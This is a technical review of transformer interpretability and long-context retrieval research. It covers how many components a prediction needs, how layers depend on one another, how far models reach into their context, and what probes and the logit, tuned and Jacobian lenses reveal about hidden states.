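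The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the full model's probabilities and the reduced model's. If the full model gives "drawer" 0.8 and "box" 0.2, and the reduced one gives 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.2. Computation density is the area under the curve of error against the fraction of connections kept, so a lower density means that fewer connections are enough to approximate the full model's output. If the error is 1 with no connections, 0.5 with 30% and 0 with all of them, the density is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.40.

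The error fell roughly linearly as the network grew, and most inputs had a medium density. In OLMo2-7B, about 30% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely token, but not the full probability distribution. The closeness formula from information flow routes worked poorly for choosing which connections to keep, so the researchers ranked them by vector size instead. A better ranking might have given lower densities.

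Density varied a lot between inputs. Inputs that were dense in one model tended to be dense in others, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.48 between pairs of models. Five models then continued 660 short prompts. Rarer words had higher density in all five. As the text grew longer, density fell in three models and stayed fairly flat in the other two. These texts were only a few dozen words long, so the result may not apply to long documents.

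*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports that in a 12-layer model the size of GPT-2 small, a typical prediction needed only eight of the 46,080 components at the answer position. A component here is one feed-forward neuron or one dimension of an attention head. The model still produced the same token when all the other components at that position were set to zero. Keeping eight random components instead never produced that token in 115 predictions.

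The two studies set different standards. Kervadec and colleagues removed connections at every position and wanted the reduced network to match all the probabilities. Oskin left the other positions intact and required the reduced network only to keep the same top token. Oskin also studied fairly confident predictions and used the known answer to search for a small set.

The count also depends on whether positive and negative contributions are allowed to cancel. Suppose two components add 6 and 3 to the answer's logit, 20 others add 0.5 each, and another 20 subtract 0.5 each. The net total is 9, and the two largest components are enough to reach 90% of it. Ignoring the signs, the total is 29, and reaching 90% takes 37 components. In Oskin's model, the typical counts were 53 with signs and 23,971 without.

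Oskin argues that the canceling contributions are mostly housekeeping. But in the example, removing only the 20 small positive contributions would lower the logit by 10, which is more than the net total. The positive contributions are therefore negligible only if the negative ones are removed too.

Two of Oskin's other results limit what such a count can explain. Removing the largest contributors lowered the answer's logit by only 42% to 50% of the amount they had contributed, because the remaining components compensated. When the search for a sufficient set began from a different starting point, about a fifth of the resulting pairs of sets shared no components. A small set that can produce the answer may therefore not be the set the model relied on.

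### Do later layers use what earlier layers compute?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether the layers of Llama 3.1 70B build on the results of earlier layers or make many small, nearly independent adjustments. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of every later layer changed. For example, if a later layer normally adds (2, 0) to the residual stream but adds (1.5, 0.5) after the skip, the change has a length of 0.71, or 35% of the original output's length.

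Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the outputs of the layers after it much more than skipping one in the second half did. The researchers recorded the largest change at any position, so strong dependence between layers should have shown up even if it was rare, at least in the ten math problems they used. The layers in the second half still mattered for the token the model was predicting, but they seem to refine that prediction largely independently of one another.

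Skipping a layer only at earlier positions had almost no effect on later tokens when the layer was in the second half of the network, apart from a few layers at the very top. Information therefore mostly has to move from one token to another in the first half.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) examines where models switch from building up information to refining a prediction. The switch came at a similar relative depth in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with or without training for long reasoning, and on both common-sense tasks and competition math.

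The location of the switch depends heavily on the measure, though. In Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, the point where layers stop erasing existing content and start strengthening it came at layer 27 to 30. The point where a lens, which converts hidden states into token predictions, begins to agree with the final output came at layer 45. By another lens-based measure, the switch in one 1.5B model came at layer 1 for grade-school math but at layer 20 or 24 for the other tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

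The depth a model needs may still vary from token to token. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that early layers mostly predict common words, which later layers replace with words that fit the context. When an answer had several tokens, the first token needed more layers than the rest. Comparing average depth across tasks could miss such differences.

### How much comes from the word and how much from its context?

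When a head reads the position of "drawer", it may pick up the word itself or information that earlier layers gathered there from the surrounding text. Oskin separated the two by putting different tokens at the same position in many contexts and recording what each component read. The token share is the fraction of the variation in these readings that depends on the token. For example, if a component reads 3.0 and 3.2 for "drawer" in two contexts, and 1.0 and 1.2 for "box", the token share is 0.99 because nearly all the variation comes from the word.

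In the first layer, the token share for attention was exactly 1, as expected, because no information had moved yet. In the later layers of the main model, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.98, so attention still read mostly the word at a position, with a varying amount of context.

The feed-forward layer reads the same position after attention has added its output. In 10 of the 12 layers, its token share was lower than attention's. Oskin takes the difference as the amount of context that attention delivered. This difference was 0.01 in the first layer and peaked at 0.54 in the second. In five similar models with other types of feed-forward units, the peak ranged from 0.19 to 0.94 and always occurred in the first half of the network. This fits the evidence from Llama that tokens exchange information mostly in the early layers.

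Context may not fully explain the difference, because attention and feed-forward layers also read different directions of the residual stream. The token share describes what is available at one position, not how much attention a head gives that position.

### When the model chooses among its own layers

An ordinary residual stream has no weights showing which earlier layers a later one uses. Attention residuals, a newer design, give each layer a softmax-weighted mix of earlier states. We can read these weights directly, much like ordinary attention weights.

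In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) tested whether the routing weights show which earlier states matter. The model had 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers grouped into blocks. It had to look up a value in a short list and choose among four answers. Javadov removed one source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. Routing mass is the average weight a source received at the final token.

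| Source | Mass in attention | Drop after removal | Mass in feed-forward | Drop after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| Latest finished block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |

Routing mass did not predict the effect of removal. In the feed-forward layers, the embedding had less than half the routing mass of the current block, but removing the embedding had about five times the effect. The latest finished block had a mass of 0.085 to 0.099, and removing it had no detectable effect.

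Part of the mismatch comes from averaging over layers, because an average weight doesn't show when a source is essential in a few layers and irrelevant in the rest. Almost all of the embedding's effect was in the first third of the network, and removing the embedding from the feed-forward layers in the last third lowered the score by only 0.002.

Javadov also ran the test on an ordinary model converted to the new format. The conversion gave the current block 84% of the weight on average, regardless of the prompt. These weights came entirely from the conversion formula, although they looked like a record of how the model selected among blocks.

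Javadov tested only one trained model, and it chose the correct answer just 54% of the time. Removing the latest finished block had no effect, but the block may still have contained useful information. When Javadov removed it, the other sources got more weight and may have supplied the same information.

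## Can a model reach everything in its context window?

A context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. With an ordinary causal mask, the final position can read every earlier token in the window, but the model may still fail to use some of them. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) includes a test in which Qwen2.5-7B had to find one relevant sentence in a long text. The model answered 36.7% of questions correctly with 4,000 tokens of text and 17.2% with 32,000, though the final position could read the relevant sentence in both cases.

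Some models also limit how far back each layer can attend. In Mistral-7B v0.1, a position can attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. Information could in theory travel further by moving one window per layer, or about 131,000 tokens over 32 layers. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) tested this by planting facts at different distances. Recall failed at a distance somewhere between 4,089 and 4,098 tokens, so the indirect route did not carry the facts.

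### Three limits on reach

The first limit is competition within the softmax. Suppose a head gives "drawer" a score 8 points higher than every other token. Its attention weight is then e⁸ (about 2,981) times that of any other token. "Drawer" gets 75% of the attention among 1,000 tokens but only 3% among 100,000, because the other tokens' small weights add up.

Passages that resemble the right one compete with it more strongly because their scores are nearly as high. *UNREAL* (2026) added either random passages or passages that a search system had picked as similar to the question. The right passage was always present, but the similar passages lowered accuracy more than the random ones did, and the gap grew as more passages were added.

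The second limit is how the model represents position. Many models, including Mistral, Llama and Qwen, use rotary position encoding (RoPE). It groups the dimensions of each query and key into pairs, called planes, and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. A plane then adds this to the attention score:

|q| |k| cos(φ + θd)

Here |q| and |k| are the lengths of the query and key in that plane, φ is the angle between them before rotation, d is the distance between the tokens and θ is the plane's rotation per token. In Mistral-7B, a full rotation takes about six tokens in the fastest plane and about five million in the slowest. If both lengths are 1 and φ is 0, the fastest plane adds 0.56 at a distance of 1,000 tokens and −0.39 at 1,001, while the slowest adds almost exactly 1 at both. Fast planes can therefore distinguish neighboring tokens, but only slow planes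 give a steady signal over long distances.

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, counts a plane as useful until it has turned by about one radian. By this rule, 39 of Mistral-7B's 64 planes are useful at 200 tokens, 26 at 3,000 and 15 at the edge of its 32,000-token window. When Oskin kept only the 15 slowest planes in keys more than 1,024 tokens back, the model still found all 38 planted codes. With only the 15 fastest, it found none of 30. The second result is harder to interpret because that change also destroyed the model's attention sink.

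The position of a distant passage hardly matters as long as it is within the range used in training. Oskin moved the stored keys of planted codes to various positions in that range, and Mistral-7B read the code correctly in all 7,500 trials. At 100,000 tokens, about three times the range, it succeeded in 21% of trials. Models have similar trouble with whole documents that exceed the range. *HeadMem* (2026) tested Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B past their 32,000-token windows on a set of retrieval tasks. Between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, Mistral's score fell from 34.8 to 16.1 and Qwen2's from 44.9 to 13.4.

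Training is the third limit. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small attention networks to find a matching item among eight. Networks with position encoding did worse on items in the middle when the match had always been first or last in the training data, but not when it had been equally likely to be anywhere. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that Hunyuan-A13B was weakest on facts 30% to 80% of the way through long inputs, and that more training on long texts made this weakness much smaller.

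### From planted facts to harder tests

The classic test of reach is needle in a haystack. As *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes it, the tester inserts a fact into a set of irrelevant passages, asks the model about it, and checks whether the answer reproduces it. Moving the fact shows how accuracy depends on position.

The best-known early result is "lost in the middle", from 2023. According to the summary in *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026), models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3 were most accurate when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the input. RULER, a set of 13 tasks from 2024, then varied the number and type of facts planted in the input. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argues that such tests are too artificial, and that a planted sentence is easier to find because it is unrelated to the surrounding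 text.

Many of these tests also let the model find the answer by matching words in the question to words in the text. NoLiMa, the benchmark behind the Qwen results above, removes that shortcut. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

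Stronger models have largely overcome this difficulty, at least in simple cases. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested models on texts of up to a million characters, roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered at least 98% of questions that combined two planted facts at every length. A harder test based on NoLiMa required models to cite two sentences, one describing a character and the other stating the general knowledge needed to answer the question.

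| Model | Cited the sentence about the character | Cited the supporting fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 29.4% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 11.8% | 6.5% |

The first column is the better measure of reach. A model that already knows the supporting fact may not bother to cite it.

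Models still have difficulty with more realistic tasks. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tested whether models could use what they had learned about a person from long histories. Every configuration was less accurate when the evidence was in the middle of histories of around 400,000 tokens or more. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy falls with length even when retrieval is perfect, so finding the evidence may not be enough. Lower accuracy in the middle also doesn't make that text safe to delete, because text that is hard to use may still contain the answer, as *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out.

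### What the heads of one model attend to

Oskin also recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B directed their attention while the model read passages from four novels. The census covered 102,400 query positions in windows of 2,048 tokens. About 60% of all attention went to sinks. Oskin defined these broadly, including newlines and the first 64 positions of each window, so the figure includes some ordinary text. The rest divided as follows:

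| What the heads attended to | Share of attention outside sinks |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Earlier copies of the current token or recent text, and the tokens next to them | 5.9% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, quotation marks and formatting | 5.8% |

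Distant content, meaning content 65 to 2,048 tokens back, therefore received only about 7% of all attention. The census didn't cover longer distances, so it can't show whether the model reaches anything 30,000 tokens back. The heads also don't fall into neat types. In the median head, the most common of the twelve kinds of reading that Oskin distinguished made up only 23% of the attention outside sinks.

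To test whether the distant attention was useful for prediction, Oskin picked 16 heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current word and used a rule that copied whatever had followed the occurrence they attended to. Adding this rule to a word-based predictor raised its agreement with the model's predictions by about 1.6 percentage points. The best rule that chose an occurrence from the text alone added just under 1 point. The heads evidently use some information beyond matching words, but Oskin didn't switch them off to test whether the model's predictions depended on them.

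These heads resemble what *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) calls retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier text into the answer. To find them, researchers plant a fact and calculate a score for each head:

retrieval score = planted tokens the head copied / all planted tokens

A head counts as copying a token if, while the model writes that token, the head's highest attention weight is on the same token in the planted fact. If the fact has ten tokens and the head does this for six of them, its score is 0.6. Heads that score above a chosen threshold are called retrieval heads. The 2024 paper reports that models keep the same retrieval heads after further training, whether on long texts or for chat.

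The score detects only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that it can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, such as those a model needs for a paraphrase.

### Matching by word or by description

Oskin's tests of reach planted a seven-digit code labeled with a word, along with three similar codes as decoys. Suppose the text gives a code for the violin. One version of the question would ask for the violin's code, and the other for the code of the stringed instrument. The second version shares no content word with the planted sentence. These are the results with a worked example near the end of the document:

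| Question and distance | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1,000 tokens | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| Description, 5,000 tokens | 63% | 44% | 84% |
| Description, 20,000 tokens | not tested | 17% | 75% |
| Description, far away | 7% | 9% | 0% |
| Same word, far away | 89% | 94% | 94% |

"Far away" means 32,000 tokens for Mistral and 128,000 for the Llama models. Without the worked example, the distant description scores were 11% for Mistral and 16% for the smaller Llama.

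The evidence that distance caused the drop is strongest for the 70B model, which read the same kind of filler text at all distances. Its accuracy fell from 75% to zero somewhere between 20,000 and 128,000 tokens. The smaller Llama read different filler text in the distant test. Without a worked example, it also got only 9% right at 3,000 tokens, so distance was not its only problem.

When the models first wrote down a name for the thing described, their accuracy at long range rose from 11% to 69% for Mistral and from 16% to 75% for the smaller Llama. When Oskin supplied the correct name, the smaller Llama read all 59 codes correctly. So a description can work at long range if the model first turns it into the right word.

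A model that reasons before answering can produce such words itself, which may partly explain why GPT-5 did so well in the tests by Banerjee and colleagues. But those tests also had no decoys of the same form, and Oskin's models are older and probably much smaller. The collapse with descriptions was found in three models, so it doesn't establish a general limit of transformers.

Word matching also affects what RULER measures. Oskin built a system that keeps the last 8,192 tokens in view and uses an index of rare words to fetch older passages. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.8 with this system and 69.9 with full attention. At 32,000 tokens, Mistral-7B scored 67.8 with the system and 75.5 with full attention. A model can apparently get much of its RULER score by finding passages that share a rare word with the question.

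### Why the passage must be there when the model reads the question

In an ordinary prompt, the document comes before the question. When the model processes the question's key word, such as "violin", its attention heads can attend to the matching passage and add information from it to the residual stream at that position. Later positions can use this information to find the code. If a system inserts the passage only after the model has processed "violin", the hidden states at that word contain no information from the passage.

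Oskin tested this by hiding the passage until a chosen point in the question. With three decoys, Mistral-7B read 75 of 81 codes correctly if the passage became visible one position before the key word, and none if it became visible one position after. When a passage arrived late, processing the question again with the passage present raised the score from 1 of 81 to 81 of 81.

Timing matters less without decoys, though the results are mixed. In one setup, the model read 8 of 16 codes when the passage became visible only at the position that predicts the first digit. In another, it read none of 28 when the passage became visible just after the key word. The passage also has to stay visible until the model has copied the code.

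Oskin's experiments differ in what they changed:

| Experiment | What changed |
|---|---|
| Attention census | Nothing |
| Asking by word or by description | The prompt |
| Naming the described thing first | The text before the answer |
| Removing fast or slow planes | The stored keys |
| Moving a distant passage | The positions of the stored keys |
| Hiding a passage until a chosen word | Which stored entries the question could read |

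The last three are run-time interventions. They show what the model can do with an altered key-value cache, which may differ from what it does in normal use.

### What theories of position bias predict

Wu and colleagues analyzed attention layers without residual connections. They proved that the drift toward early tokens, familiar from attention rollout, leaves nearly all influence with the first token in a deep enough network. A penalty for distance works against this. If each layer's attention falls by a factor of e^(−m) per token, the influence of a token x positions back after t layers is roughly proportional to

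[(t + x)! / (t! x!)] × e^(−mx)

The first factor, the number of routes, grows with distance, while the second shrinks. Influence is greatest at a distance of t / (e^m − 1). With m = 0.1, that is 95 tokens back after 10 layers and 285 after 30. Adding layers moves this peak toward earlier text, and a stronger penalty moves it toward recent text. According to the theory, rotary encoding has an effect similar to that of an explicit penalty, but weaker.

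Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that residual connections let later tokens keep some influence as the network gets infinitely deep, provided the total weight given to attention over all layers stays finite. If that total grows without limit, all influence still ends up at the first token.

Chowdhury found that rotary encoding made almost no difference to the U-shaped influence in untrained networks. A trained Qwen2-0.5B had the same broad shape, with added spikes at the boundaries between documents.

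These studies measured how sensitive the output is to small changes at each position, not whether the model can retrieve a fact. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to retrieval for future work, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that this sensitivity measures accuracy. The strong results for GPT-5 show that an architecture's built-in bias doesn't necessarily prevent retrieval.

Rotary encoding can still matter after training, even if it doesn't cause the original U shape. The method in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* adjusts the encoding at run time according to the question. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000.

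### How attention settles as the context grows

Another theory describes how much attention's output changes as more text of the same kind arrives. *Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues, 2025) defines token sample complexity as the rate at which attention's output over n tokens approaches its output over infinitely many tokens.

An ordinary average has an error proportional to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Attention can settle more slowly, with an error proportional to 1/n^β, where β is below 0.5. The exponent depends on what the paper calls the attention horizon, H, which is larger when attention scores vary more between typical tokens. For normally distributed tokens, the predicted exponent is

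β = 1 / (2(1 + H²))

If H is 1, β is 0.25 and halving the error requires 16 times as many tokens. This prediction matched simulations well. In BigBird, a model that reads in both directions, errors on real text also fell more slowly than 1/√n, and even more slowly when H was larger.

Bohbot and colleagues also tested BigBird on sorting scientific papers into 11 categories. Accuracy was 86.4% with full attention and 84.5% when each query could attend to only a random quarter of the keys. Doubling the number of keys added only 0.7 points.

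We can learn little from this result about whether a model can find a single fact. Many words in a paper reveal its subject, so a random quarter of them is usually enough to identify it. But if only one token contains the answer, a random quarter of the keys will miss it three times out of four. The attention output can therefore nearly converge on average even when the sample omits the token needed to answer a question.

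### Measuring reach on your own model

A useful test separates distance, wording and competition, because a model may handle each one alone but fail on a combination.

1. Choose a filler text of the kind the model will read in practice. Keep its total length fixed and plant a made-up fact at, say, five distances from the question. Repeat with a shorter text to separate the effect of distance from that of length.
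2. Ask about each fact in two ways, once with a word from the planted sentence and once with a description that shares no content word with it. Include a distance of about 1,000 tokens to check that the model understands the task.
3. Run each version with no competing facts and with three of the same form. Choosing randomly among four codes gives 25%, so only scores above that are evidence of retrieval.
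4. Remove the fact and ask again. Correct answers now come from memory, guessing or clues in the text.
5. Use enough trials. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, calculate that a margin of error of 10 percentage points takes 97 trials per condition, and 5 points takes 385. Five distances, two wordings and two levels of competition make 20 conditions, or 1,940 runs at the wider margin.
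6. If the model's internals are available, record how much attention the planted fact gets, both from the question's key word and from the position that predicts the answer. Look at the retrieval heads separately, since an average over all heads mostly reflects sinks and local reading.
7. Divide each attention weight by the weight the token would get if attention were spread evenly. In a tiny model tested by Rizwan and colleagues, the first token's share fell from 32% to 13% as the text grew from 96 to 768 tokens. Relative to an even spread, it rose from 30 times to 97 times.

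Comparing attention with the answers then suggests what to check next:

| Attention to the fact | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model probably used the fact. Hide it to confirm. | The model may have found the fact but failed to use it. |
| Low | The information may have come by another route or from memory. | The model probably didn't find the fact. Move it closer or use its exact word. |

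Users of a commercial model can still do the first five steps. They can measure how far into its context the model can reach, but they can't tell whether a wrong answer began with the model failing to attend to the fact.

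## What can be read from hidden states, and does the model use it?

When a model gives a wrong answer, the right information may never have reached the position where the model answers, or it may have arrived without affecting the output. Probes and lenses help distinguish these cases by reading hidden states directly. They can show that information is present, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention.

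### Training and testing a probe

Suppose we want to know whether the location of the key has reached the final "the" in "Ana put the red key in the drawer. The key is in the". A probe can test this:

1. Write a few thousand prompts of this kind with different names, objects and places, and label each prompt with its place.
2. Run the model on each prompt and save the hidden state at the final position after, say, layer 20.
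3. Train the probe to predict the label from the hidden state. A linear probe computes one weighted sum for each place and picks the highest.
4. Test the probe on new prompts.

The position probed determines what the test means. A probe at "drawer" would succeed even on the embedding, because the hidden state there starts out encoding that word. It can succeed at the final "the" only if information has moved there. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each layer, but reporting the best of 64 test scores would exaggerate the result, since some layers do well by luck.

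Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, took several precautions of this kind with Qwen3.6-27B. Each prompt had a passage in one of 20 languages, a table that paired some languages with symbols, and a question. The question asked what language the passage was in, what that language's symbol was, what the symbol of a different, named language was, or whether the passage contained a question mark. Mazaheri kept all the prompts about the same passage together in either the training or the test data, so that the probe couldn't succeed by recognizing a passage, and chose the layer using only the training data.

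A single probe for all four questions identified the language 80.8% of the time when the question asked for it, and 57.5% of the time when the question was about question marks. When Mazaheri shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure, the accuracy was 9.0%, a little above the 5% expected from guessing. Information about the language was therefore present at the position where the model answers, even when the model didn't need it.

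Shuffled labels can expose luck and errors in the procedure, but they can't show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own ability to learn the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure this. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, for example 1 for "drawer" and "shelf" and 2 for "box" and "bag", and uses the same labels in training and testing. The model has no such categories, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label. If a probe scores 90% on the real task and 85% on the control task, memorization could explain most of its success, whereas a control score of 30% would make the result much more convincing.

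### Why later layers can be easier to read

Each layer computes its hidden states from those of the layer before. Taken together, the states after layer 20 therefore can't contain more information about the prompt than the states after layer 10. This is an example of the data processing inequality:

I(V; H₂₀) ≤ I(V; H₁₀)

Here V is a fact in the prompt, and H₁₀ and H₂₀ are the hidden states at all positions after layers 10 and 20. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Yet probes often do better in later layers.

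One reason is that the inequality applies to all positions together, so a single position can still gain information when attention brings it in from elsewhere. Before the first layer, the vector at the final "the" is the same whether the key is in a drawer or a box. If a probe can read the key's location from that position at a later layer, the information has moved there from other positions.

A later layer can also put the same information into a simpler form. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, a and b, each either 1 or −1, and a linear probe is used to detect whether they are equal. The state contains the answer, but the probe gets at most three of the four cases right because no weighted sum separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the next layer adds a third entry equal to a × b, the probe can get all four right, although the third entry adds no new information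 about the prompt.

Probe accuracy measures how easily a certain kind of probe can read information from hidden states, not how much information they contain. A good score on new prompts proves that some information is present, but a poor score may only mean that this kind of probe can't read it.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe looks for one thing that the researcher chose in advance. A lens instead turns a hidden state into a ranked list of words, with no labels needed. The oldest is the logit lens, from 2020, which treats a hidden state h from a middle layer as if it were the final one:

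softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here, norm is the model's final normalization, and W_U is the matrix that converts the final state into logits. The method assumes that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, is biased toward certain tokens, and fails completely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

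The tuned lens, from 2023, trains a correction for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction. It predicts the next token well, but it can hide the intermediate steps. In one comparison, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red", but the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network, apparently before the model had worked out the answer. In the earliest layers, the tuned lens did better than the logit lens only because it adds a constant to every hidden state, whatever the input.

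### The Jacobian lens

That comparison comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Anthropic released it in July 2026. The J-lens doesn't train a correction to match the output. It measures how changes in a hidden state affect the final states:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

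The hidden state h_ℓ,t is at layer ℓ and position t, and the final state h_final,t′ is at the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens from text similar to a model's training data. This gives one matrix per layer, which researchers can then apply to any hidden state at that layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives the logit lens.

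For example, suppose hidden states have two entries, which at the end of the network are the logits for "red" and "drawer". A middle layer contains the state (1, 0). Ignoring normalization, the logit lens gives "red" a score of 1 and "drawer" a score of 0. But suppose J has the rows (0.2, 0) and (0.9, 1), because later layers usually turn the first entry into the second. Then Jh is (0.2, 0.9), so "drawer" ranks first.

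Averaging matters because the effect of a hidden state depends on the prompt. Suppose we slightly strengthen the direction for "spider" in three prompts and record how much three words' logits rise:

| Prompt | "spider" | "eight" | "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many legs it has | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| What it spins | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A story about a garden | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

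In the first prompt alone, the direction appears to mean "eight". The average removes most of what is specific to each question and leaves "spider". The matrices Golden computed for single prompts reproduce the model's output exactly, but they mix what a state means with how the model uses it in that prompt.

Including later positions also matters. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, illustrates this in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" because the word may be useful later, although it is unlikely to come next. A lens based only on the next token can easily miss it. According to Nanda, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests.

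The J-lens measures propagation. Each Jacobian measures how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, including effects that attention carries to other positions. Attention rollout and RIFT estimate such effects from attention weights, while the Jacobian also accounts for value vectors and feed-forward layers. But the averaged matrix J describes how information typically travels in a model rather than in one prompt, so it is the same whether or not any later position attended to "drawer".

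Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a word that was neither in the prompt nor in the answer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens found these words more reliably than the other lenses in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small in two sets and large in four. Ten prompts were enough to build a J-lens that beat the other two.

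### Does the model use what the lens shows?

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the words in the lens affect the answer by swapping one word for another in the hidden state. Each word has its own direction at each layer, given by a row of W_U J_ℓ. The researchers measured how strongly two words' directions were present in a hidden state, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. A state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant".

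With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Making the exchange at every position changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a similar unstated step, such exchanges produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Exchanging the intermediate words, such as "spider", took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than exchanging the answers, such as "8". If the direction for "spider" had worked only because it contained some of the answer "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth. The model therefore apparently used the intermediate word to compute the answer.

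Another experiment compared probes with the J-lens. The researchers built a simple probe direction for each unspoken word and split it into a part made from a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the remainder from changing the J-lens directions in later layers. A probe can therefore find a direction that is mostly unimportant for the answer.

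Whether the model uses a word that appears in the lens also depends on the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in four kinds of task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, and changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it had to name a famous author in that language. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so that task didn't depend on the word in the lens.

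In the reverse case, the model broke lines of text at the right width although no numbers appeared in the lens, so it was evidently using a count that the lens didn't show. When asked for the length of a line, it answered correctly and numbers did appear. Swapping those numbers changed the length it reported but not where it broke lines. These tests used only 8 passages in Spanish or other languages and 11 for line length.

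Mazaheri found another problem with using the lens to estimate influence. In the test with languages and symbols, he copied either the residual stream at layer 39, that layer's attention output, or the output of a single head from a run with one language into a run with another. He then measured how far each change moved the lens toward the new language and the answer toward that language's symbol.

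| What was copied | Shift in the lens | Shift in the answer | Switched to the new symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 1.83 | 2.56 | 29 of 80 |
| Attention output | 1.68 | 0.44 | 1 of 80 |
| One head's output | 1.63 | 0.35 | 0 of 80 |

The shifts in the lens were nearly equal, but the effects on the answer differed about sevenfold, so a large change in the lens is not evidence of an equally large effect on behavior.

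The same study used the lens to locate a transfer of information between positions. Copying layer 39's attention output changed the lens reading about 16 times as much when the question depended on the language as when it asked about question marks. The table and passage were the same for both questions, so the model apparently moved more information about the language when the question depended on it. Mazaheri couldn't find where in the passage that information came from.

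### What the Jacobian lens misses

The J-lens can only identify concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears as two words, and "blackmail" may appear only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a version for longer words by averaging hidden states from passages where the word would come next. This version detected "blackmail", but it sometimes skipped intermediate steps and showed the answer, as the tuned lens does.

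A list of words also doesn't show how the words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together whether the model is counting a spider's legs or reading about eight spiders. Some lists make no sense to a human reader.

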